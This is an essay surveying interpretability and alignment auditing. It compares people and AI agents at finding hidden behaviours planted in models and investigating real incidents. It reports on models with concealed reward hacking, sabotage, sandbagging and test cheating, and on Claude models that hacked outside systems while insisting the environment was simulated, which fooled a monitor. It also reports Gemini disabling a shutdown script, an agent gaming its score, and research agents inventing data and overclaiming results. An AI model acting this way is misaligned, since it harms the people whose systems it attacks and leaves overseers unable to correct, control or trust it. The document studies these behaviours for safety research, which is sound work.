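| What a feature does to the output | An agent that rarely tried steering | Score: no reward for finding out | Score the output too |
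| A general theory drawn from one car circuit | Experts | Judgement | Look for a second example |

When people notice more than a pipeline because it lacks data, their advantage disappears quickly. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using passages, descriptions and the words from the Jacobian lens together, and in some cases a Claude agent did the choosing. Once someone has added the missing information, software can use it for every neuron in the model, while a person has to remember to look each time.

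A bad score takes longer to correct because a program optimizing it gets no sign that anything is wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent kept rephrasing an answer instead of experimenting, which was a reasonable way to raise its score. Someone has to notice that the score doesn't match the purpose of the work. Once the score is changed, software can optimize the new one just as persistently, including any flaws it has.

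Choosing the question is harder to automate. A program built to list everything that activates neuron 4e:55 could have done so perfectly and returned "cat faces and car fronts". Cammarata asked why those things share a neuron, and considers that question much more important than how many things count as one job. Shone and Dunlap similarly got further with "John" by asking what the neuron adds.

Choosing what to study takes similar judgement. testingthewaters points out that interpretability is partly meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, so the prompts researchers choose affect how hard the problem looks. A description of how a neuron responds to ordinary web text can't show that the researchers should have studied something else.

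Questions also come from real events. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has recently put significant effort into investigating incidents in which Claude models misbehaved. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in the situation led it to do so. They also have to explain the causes to the public. A catalogue of every neuron might help them, but they would still have to decide which incident to investigate and what would count as a satisfactory explanation.

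If people have a lasting advantage, it is probably in choosing good questions. The car circuit is a reason not to exaggerate this advantage, since good researchers chose an interesting question but then accepted a single example as the answer for six years. Agents may also learn to propose good questions, and none of these cases compares their questions with people's. A fair test would give people and agents the same model and tools but no question, then ask outside researchers to judge the questions each proposed without knowing whose they were.

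## Who finds hidden behaviours in a whole model, people or agents?

An analyst could describe every neuron in a model correctly and still not know whether the model has a dangerous habit. Researchers look for such habits in alignment audits. They test the auditors with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it. The first group knows what the behaviour is, so it can tell what the auditors missed.

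### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic published the results of one such game in March 2025. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training in ways its developers didn't intend. The researchers then trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

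Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 99 percent. A team's success also doesn't prove that browsing a model's features works, because auditors can learn a lot from text alone. The same project introduced a way to make a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

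Repeating the game with people would give a clearer answer, but a person who knows the objective can't play again. Auditors also vary in skill, and there are few experts to recruit. Researchers can restart agents from scratch as often as they like, so most of the evidence about which tools help comes from agents.

### Agents on the same task

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that played the same game. It could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one example, it used those tools to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested and confirmed the hypothesis.

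The agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of single runs. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42 percent.

If runs are independent and each has a 13 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - 0.87^{\,n}$$

which is 43 percent for four runs and 75 percent for ten. Extra runs therefore help only if the agent that combines them can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

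The human teams did better, with three successes out of four, but the comparison is rough. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, which probably raised its score. The agent also sometimes lost track of what it had learned during a long investigation, which is less likely to happen to a person.

Anthropic found that using interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning. An outsider studying a closed model can't do either. Even a company's staff may learn less from the data when nobody planted the behaviour, because there may be no small set of documents that explains it.

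Anthropic built two other agents at the same time. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher specifies, and in 88 percent of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, looking for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

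### Did interpretability tools help the agents?

A result from one game may depend on the model used, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each is a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring one country's interests or cheating on programming tests. The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained them all not to confess.

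An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for more than 11,000 investigations in all. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one is true.

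| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, using prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, using prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The model continues a reply begun for it, using prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of another agent's conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

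The three best tools use only text. They worked because the helper model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Five of the tools read or changed the model's activations. Whether they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model to have the hidden behaviour and how they had trained it not to confess. The milder training against confessing only showed the model examples of good concealment, while the stricter training also penalised confessions.

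| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | About 0 |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in individual cases. For example, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when users discussed specific laws. In one version of that model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features, because features for regulation and criticism of government gave it a topic to ask about. Two of the text tools did better, with 15 of 16 each.

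This was a harsh test of SAEs. The agent received features from 50 general-purpose prompts, after software had filtered out positions where the features had no common theme. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances might not activate any distinctive features on those prompts. Someone exploring by hand would try new prompts as they formed suspicions, so we shouldn't conclude that browsing features would be useless to a person.

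Some of the failures came from the agent, not the tools. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked whether the model was writing answers that only passed the tests. An experienced programmer might have thought to check this, but no people took part.

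Access to more evidence could make the agent worse at finding hidden behaviours. Models steered toward honesty often produced false confessions, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents given summaries of another agent's conversations questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect such problems to shrink as agents become more capable.

Text tools sometimes fail too. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game, in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests. Auditors who could only exchange text with the models couldn't reliably tell which ones were underperforming, and simple ways of reading the models' internals weren't reliable either.

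### What did a person add to an automated audit?

The closest thing to a direct comparison is an audit that used no feature browsing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions as controls. An agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote a report on each model. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

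Bowman classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. The agent's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had usually noticed the sabotage in the other two as well. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined the summaries. For example, if 5 of 2,100 conversations scored the maximum of 10 for sabotage and the rest averaged 2, the overall average would be only 2.02. Bowman instead read the highest-scoring conversations, and found many incriminating ones by sorting them by how bizarre the model's behaviour was.

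This favours people, but software could copy much of what Bowman did. A program could easily put the most suspicious conversations at the top of its report. Deciding which ones involved real sabotage is harder, because all five models behaved erratically at times. One of the harmless models gave a clearly false report while monitoring another AI, and Bowman had to judge whether that was part of a pattern.

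The saboteurs were also easy targets because Treutlein and colleagues didn't train them to hide, and some stated in their written reasoning that they intended to do harm. If a model only did slightly worse work than it could, there would be no single incriminating conversation for a person to find.

### Auditing with graphs and neurons

Two projects from 2026 give agents more direct ways to use a model's internals. One, *Circuit Oracle* by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, describes a group of agents that answer plain-language questions, such as whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features. The agents follow links through attribution graphs and can steer features to test their ideas.

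The researchers tested the system on three safety-related tasks: detecting when a simple classifier built on a model's activations relied on irrelevant features, recovering secrets from models trained not to reveal them, and finding changes to a model's features that would make the model answer requests it normally refuses. On each task, the system roughly matched or outperformed task-specific methods that didn't use the graph.

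If Circuit Oracle is reliable, it could save experts hours of work on each graph. But it matched a method that doesn't use the graph, which is weaker evidence that the graph was needed. Someone also has to find a revealing prompt before there is a graph to analyse.

Shone and Dunlap describe a way to start without such a prompt when the behaviour comes from fine-tuning. They compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning, which helps them use the weights to find the neurons behind the new behaviour. They tested this on models with backdoors, which misbehave when a particular trigger appears, on models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and on models that had picked up a trait from data that didn't seem to mention it.

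In the same study, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose which neurons to use, so nobody had to read through them. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

Shone and Dunlap also examined models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked the models questions could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone, so this is a good example of what examining a model's internals can add.

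Comparing neurons requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared. Companies have such copies of their own models, but a frontier model goes through so much training that many neurons probably change for harmless reasons.

### How much did internal readings add to a real investigation?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. Investigators wanted to know whether this reasoning matched what was going on inside the model.

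They used two tools to read its activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a paragraph describing what a set of activations represents. The template lens, or T-lens, measures how much an activation resembles the ones that usually come before a particular word.

The T-lens showed signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions where Mythos 5 had written that the environment was simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in similar text. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. For 44 of these, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the environment was real.

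Both results hint at doubts that the model didn't write down. Anthropic considers them only weak evidence, partly because NLA outputs are sometimes made up. The T-lens difference is small, and the NLA count has no matched control, so we don't know the count's false positive rate.

The NLA also described some of Mythos 5's answers to later questions as rationalisations. Anthropic suggests that the NLA may only have been describing the text, since the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. If so, the investigators learned nothing from the NLA that they couldn't have learned by reading the text.

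The investigators made a better comparison for an unreleased research model involved in another of the incidents. In 210 answers, that model wrote that it wouldn't attack a real target but continued its task anyway, and the NLA gave a steady signal of rationalisation in 10 of them. It gave no reliable signal when the model stopped, but the model stopped only 15 times on the same question. Even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no signal in any of those 15 answers.

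The investigators learned more from experiments on the transcripts, in which they restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to its harmful plan and added evidence that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. When they added a line stating outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never carried out the original plan, though in some runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

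Anthropic's investigators trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But written reasoning can mislead. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

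Software did a large share of the work. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for other incidents, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reading just the flagged ones at a minute each would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work. Language models also graded most of the answers and experiments. The investigators designed these graders and read flagged results, but couldn't check all of them.

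Anthropic doesn't say how many of the NLA descriptions people read, but its staff chose which moments to test and what to change. They sometimes disagreed about what it would mean for a model to "believe" something. An earlier automated search had missed a group of relevant transcripts, which Anthropic found while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator. One of those transcripts contained the fourth incident.

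Companies also report some of this work in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's agent that holds conversations with a model found behaviours described in the Claude 4 system card, but it used only the model's text, not its activations. Smith, Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind point to a more direct use of internals, in which Anthropic researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested. They did this because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

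Internal readings may matter more in future investigations. Lindsey cites a recent system card's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If this trend continues, investigators will learn less from the evidence they currently trust most.

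### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

Planted behaviours let researchers count what auditors miss, which they can't do for a natural behaviour that nobody has found. They are especially useful for comparing tools, because every auditor faces the same problem. The absolute success rates are much less informative, because they vary with the kind of model and nobody knows which kind is closer to a future frontier model. Across all the tools in AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3 percent on the easiest kind and 22.2 percent on the hardest, even though both kinds had the same 14 behaviours.

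Some features of these tests make the auditor's job too easy. The researchers add each behaviour with a short period of extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues point out that such training changes a small, readable part of the model. A habit that developed over months of training could be spread much more widely. Every model in AuditBench also has a hidden behaviour, so an agent that always reported one would not be penalised for false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by including two harmless models.

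Other features of AuditBench make it too hard. Its models were specially trained to resist confessing, while many natural faults are easy to see once someone asks the right question. An agent may also find a real fault that the base model already had and get no credit for it.

The incidents in September's assessment also show a kind of failure that most of these games leave out. Anthropic had already described milder forms of the same reckless and biased reasoning in earlier system cards. It missed how serious the problem could become because its audits before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted way to succeed. Reading more features on ordinary prompts probably wouldn't have revealed this, because a person or an agent would first have had to think of putting the model in that situation.

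## How can people and agents divide the work?

In Anthropic's investigation of the hacking incidents, Claude reviewed millions of flagged transcripts and people chose the experiments. Other groups have given software different jobs, such as sorting an attribution graph, running experiments or explaining results to a beginner. People then spend much of their time checking the software's work.

### Software sorts the graph and a person checks it

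Birardi and Paulo's software for attribution graphs uses a method called probe prompting. A language model reads a prompt and its answer, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin", and lists the concepts involved, perhaps "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital". A person checks the list, and the software then runs a short test sentence for each concept, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and records how strongly each feature in the graph responds to each word.

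Fixed rules name and group the features based on these responses. A feature that responds most to "Dallas" in nearly every sentence gets the name "Dallas". If a feature responds most to "is" just before the name of a city, it probably helps the model produce that name, so it gets a label like "Say (Austin)".

These names can be better than ordinary automated labels. One feature in the Dallas graph was labelled "AssemblyCulture", but probe prompting named it "(texas) related". The feature activated most strongly on a passage from a Texas government document, which supports the new name. An analyst can look up that passage much faster than they can invent a name.

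Some failures are obvious, as when the software produced no usable groups for a French prompt about the opposite of "petit" because the test sentences were in English. It is harder to notice that a concept is missing from the list, because a feature for that concept will still respond most to some word and may be named after that word.

The usual scores for a simplified graph don't reveal such mistakes. They measure how much of the influence on the answer passes through the features the software kept, so someone could shuffle those features among the groups and get nearly the same scores. To check the groups, an analyst has to read dashboards or try steering.

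Checking the software's work can easily take longer than doing the work by hand. The software sorted 458 features of the Dallas graph into groups. Checking every feature would take more than seven and a half hours at one minute each, while an experienced analyst can work through a graph by hand in about two hours. The software therefore saves time only if the analyst checks whole groups or a sample.

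Network motif analysis, which biologists developed for studying gene networks, ignores what features mean and looks at how they connect. Software counts each pattern of links among three nodes. In a feedforward loop, for example, A influences C both directly and through B. The software then rewires the graph at random many times, keeping the number of links at each node and the order of the layers, and calculates

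$$Z = \frac{\text{count in the real graph} - \text{average count in the random graphs}}{\text{standard deviation in the random graphs}}$$

One developer analyzed 99 graphs from Neuronpedia and found that feedforward loops were unusually common in every one, with an average $Z$-score of about 26. An analyst could use the strongest loops to decide which links to read first, or look for graphs with unusual patterns.

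A high count may not mean much, though. A model often has similar features in successive layers, like the seven Copenhagen features in the Zagreb example. If each of those influenced all the later ones, they would form 35 feedforward loops that all represented the same idea. Graphs for different kinds of tasks also had very similar patterns overall, so an analyst still has to read the features to learn what a graph is about.

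### An agent runs the experiments and a person reads the record

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes Scribe, an agent that carries out whole experiments. Scribe works in a Jupyter notebook, which keeps code, charts and comments in one document. Scribe can load a large model once and fix a mistake by rerunning one step. A person can later read the experiment from start to finish, without sorting through near-identical scripts.

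In one test, Goodfire's researchers asked Scribe to find interesting features in a model trained on DNA, giving it the model, a sparse autoencoder for the model and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. Scribe found a feature that responds to ribosomal RNA. Researchers had already highlighted this feature in their paper on the model, so Goodfire's team knew it was real and could easily check the result. A feature that nobody had seen before would have been harder to judge.

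Agents may also notice things that an expert in neural networks would miss. For example, the DNA model behaves differently when it reads TAA, TAG and TGA. Someone who knows little biology might see three random triplets, but an agent is likely to recognise them as the codes that mark the end of a protein.

But Goodfire found its agents were too optimistic. When a bug or a blocked download stopped an experiment, an agent might invent data and plot the trend it expected. Agents described mediocre results as meaningful, or emphasised the one input in a hundred that worked. They also treated 100 percent accuracy as a breakthrough when it came from an error in their code.

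A second agent can catch some of these faults. For example, GPT-5 spotted an error in an experiment by Claude Sonnet 4 after reading the transcript. Both are 2025 models, and Goodfire expects many of the faults to disappear as models improve. A critic model from a different company may help, since two copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake.

Goodfire recommends running several agents on the same open-ended question, because only one of them needs to find something useful. But running more agents also produces more false discoveries. If each of 20 agents has a 5 percent chance of reporting a convincing but wrong result, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one such report is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent.

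Goodfire considers human verification the main bottleneck. If ten agents each finish one experiment an hour, day and night, they produce 240 notebooks a day. A person who takes 20 minutes to read a notebook can read 24 in eight hours.

Goodfire argues that this backlog does less harm than unread software would, because researchers can continue with related questions before checking old results. The argument holds only if nobody builds on those results. If an agent uses an unchecked finding to plan its next ten experiments, a mistake could waste all ten.

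Reading a notebook carefully also doesn't reveal what the agent never considered. Much of what researchers know about a project, including which ideas they have already tried and abandoned, is in old conversations. An agent without this background may spend a night retrying an idea that already failed, and a reviewer who also lacks it may not notice.

### A language model explains the charts to a beginner

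People with little training could also do some of the exploring if software explained what they were looking at. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web tool for this. The tool analyses OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion parameters, and draws heat maps, maps of similar tasks and graphs of features. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can read images, writes a plain-language explanation of each chart.

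Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions about each of the three kinds of analysis. Novices got 95 percent right, people with intermediate experience 98 percent and experts 100 percent. The correlation between experience and score was not statistically significant (0.30, $p = 0.23$). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the tool reduced barriers for beginners.

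The study gives only weak support for this. Novices got less than half a question wrong on average, so the questions may have been too easy to separate beginners from experts. With 18 people, even a correlation of 0.45 would not have been significant. Eidt and Feldhus also don't report a comparison group that saw the charts without the explanations, so the students might have done as well with the charts alone.

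Some students said the main graph of features overwhelmed them, and they often turned to the person running the study for context. They preferred charts they could explore, including a rotating map and a view of one small part of the graph. If beginners need an expert beside them, the tool won't save the expert much time.

Eidt and Feldhus also checked the explanations, using software that broke each one into separate claims and compared them with the data behind the chart. In total, the software accepted 628 of 667 claims, or 94 percent. This kind of check works well for claims like "layer 12 had the highest activation".

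For more abstract claims, the software asked the model that had written the explanation whether they were plausible. One claim about what early layers do passed because it matched "a well-established general principle", which isn't evidence about OLMo-2. The same explanation mentioned a feature for country capitals in layer 4, which is fairly early for something that specific. An explanation can also describe a chart correctly when the chart represents the model poorly. ELIA's graphs came from a transcoder with only 512 features per layer, so each feature probably had to represent many different things.

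Beginners are the least able to notice these problems, and people are often most confident about features they understand badly. The tool might be safer if it let beginners test a claim themselves, for example by changing the prompt and predicting the result.

### How much can a person check by sampling?

In all of these arrangements, people can check only part of what the software produces. A random sample is a good way to estimate how often the software makes a common mistake. Parkhamchuk and Payne's 19 failures in 50 labels suggest a true failure rate between about 26 and 52 percent. Even 26 percent is too high for anyone to trust those labels without checking.

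A larger sample can show that failures are uncommon. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random labels is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect sample:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If someone checks 300 labels and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. At five minutes per label, this takes 25 hours, whether the dictionary has 10,000 features or 10 million. But even with a failure rate below 1 percent, the larger dictionary could still have nearly 100,000 wrong labels.

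Sampling works badly for finding something rare. Suppose that 10 of the 10 million features matter, perhaps because they are active when the model deceives someone. In a random sample of $n$ features, the chance of including at least one of them is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{10}$$

Here are some results, assuming that a person reads one feature a minute for 2,000 hours a year:

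| Features read at random | Reading time | Chance of including at least one that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 month | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10 months | 10% |
| 670,000 | 5.6 years | 50% |
| 2.6 million | 22 years | 95% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the reader recognises an important feature in a minute. Hiring ten people would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total work.

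### Who checks the ranking?

Ranking can make the search much more efficient. Without it, a person who reads features for a month would almost certainly reach none of the ten important ones. Suppose instead that software scores every feature for how suspicious it looks, and the person spends the month reading the top 10,000. If each important feature independently has an even chance of making that list, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9 percent.

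This calculation assumes that the software's mistakes are independent. If all ten features do similar things and the labelling model mislabels them in the same way, they could all end up near the bottom. This could easily happen if the labels cover only the features' input and the features are best described by their output.

Almost everything people see in these tools has already been ranked. Dashboards show the passages that activate a feature most strongly, search results put the closest labels first, and attribution graphs keep the most influential nodes. A poor ranking can hide evidence that the software has already found, as happened in the audit of saboteurs until Bowman sorted the conversations differently.

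Checking a random sample of low-ranked features isn't enough to show that a ranking is safe. If someone reads 300 of them and finds nothing important, as many as 1 percent of the rest could still matter. That would be about 100,000 features, far more than the ten in question.

A better test is to plant some known cases and see where the software ranks them. If all 30 planted cases reach the top of the list, the software would probably catch at least 90 percent of similar ones. But natural cases may be harder to spot than planted ones.

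Analysts can also compare two rankings that use different information, such as the text that activates a feature and the words the feature promotes. Suppose that one ranking leads them to eight important features and the other to six, with four in common. They have found ten altogether. If the two rankings make independent mistakes, the estimated total is

$$\frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12$$

so about two are still missing. If both rankings tend to miss the same features, the real number missing will be higher.

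Someone other than the ranking's designer should choose the planted cases, because designers will probably think of the same cases they built the ranking to catch. That person needs to understand what could go wrong in the model, but doesn't need to read millions of features.

### What do the leading teams want from interpretability?

How much time people spend exploring also depends on what research leaders think interpretability is for. By December 2025, Smith, Nanda and their colleagues at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, partly because progress had disappointed them. They now measure progress on concrete safety problems with proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal.

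In the main example, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less aware of being tested. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had dropped to zero, and steering raised it to about 8 percent. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although researchers had worked on them for years.

Smith and colleagues therefore recommend trying simple methods first. They once investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. Once they told it clearly that shutting down took priority, it always complied, so they stopped without examining any features.

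They still consider sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for, which is also where exploration by hand makes the most sense. They think a purpose-built dataset usually works better when a researcher already has a clear question. They also trust behavioural tests more than dashboards. A feature that looks related to being tested is weaker evidence than a steering experiment that changes how often the model attempts blackmail.

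They advise researchers to limit open-ended exploration, and their own team aims for two weeks. Researchers can continue after that, but should first look for a task that could confirm what they think they have found. A strict limit might have ended the months-long study of curve neurons early, but a check after two weeks might also have helped Cammarata, Goh and colleagues decide which of their many tests were worth doing.

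One reader objected that the most important scientific breakthroughs often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world. Smith and colleagues concede this might be right and want part of the field to work that way. But they think too many researchers already follow their curiosity because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the related worry that methods will survive because they improve a score, even if they add little understanding.

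The two companies' teams also work differently. According to Smith and colleagues, Lindsey's team at Anthropic often starts with an interesting question and tries features, steering and other tools until it understands what is happening. Lindsey mainly uses measurable tasks as a final check. In one project, the team began by asking what a model's "Assistant" character is, and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model that seemed to represent that character.

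Smith and colleagues think this works partly because Lindsey's team has good judgement and is among the first to see inside new frontier models, where there is a lot left to discover. Outsiders who explore older open models may need stricter limits, since others have probably already made the easy discoveries.

Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift, toward safety work that Lindsey expects to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team investigates incidents and is working on ways to monitor models for misbehaviour that doesn't appear in their written reasoning. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

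These priorities probably leave different amounts of work for people who explore by hand. A monitor must read the activations of far more conversations than people could inspect, so software must do nearly all of this, though people can help design the monitor and investigate its alarms. People have more to explore when they investigate one serious incident, because they start with a particular transcript and can change it to test their ideas. Anthropic is still supporting tools for this kind of work. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey released an interactive demo of their improved Jacobian lens on Neuronpedia.

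Neither team's shift shows which parts of the work people should keep. Smith and colleagues count systematic investigations by agents among the field's successes, but their advice on choosing problems would apply equally if an agent chose them. Similarly, incidents need to be explained whether a person or an agent does it.

Measurable tasks may also be easier to automate. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to misbehave less, and improved their scores on the targeted public benchmarks for all ten kinds of misbehaviour without reducing their capabilities. This wasn't interpretability research, but it shows how far agents can get when they can use a score to check whether they are succeeding.

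People then have to make sure the score measures the right thing. Smith and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly tells itself to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.
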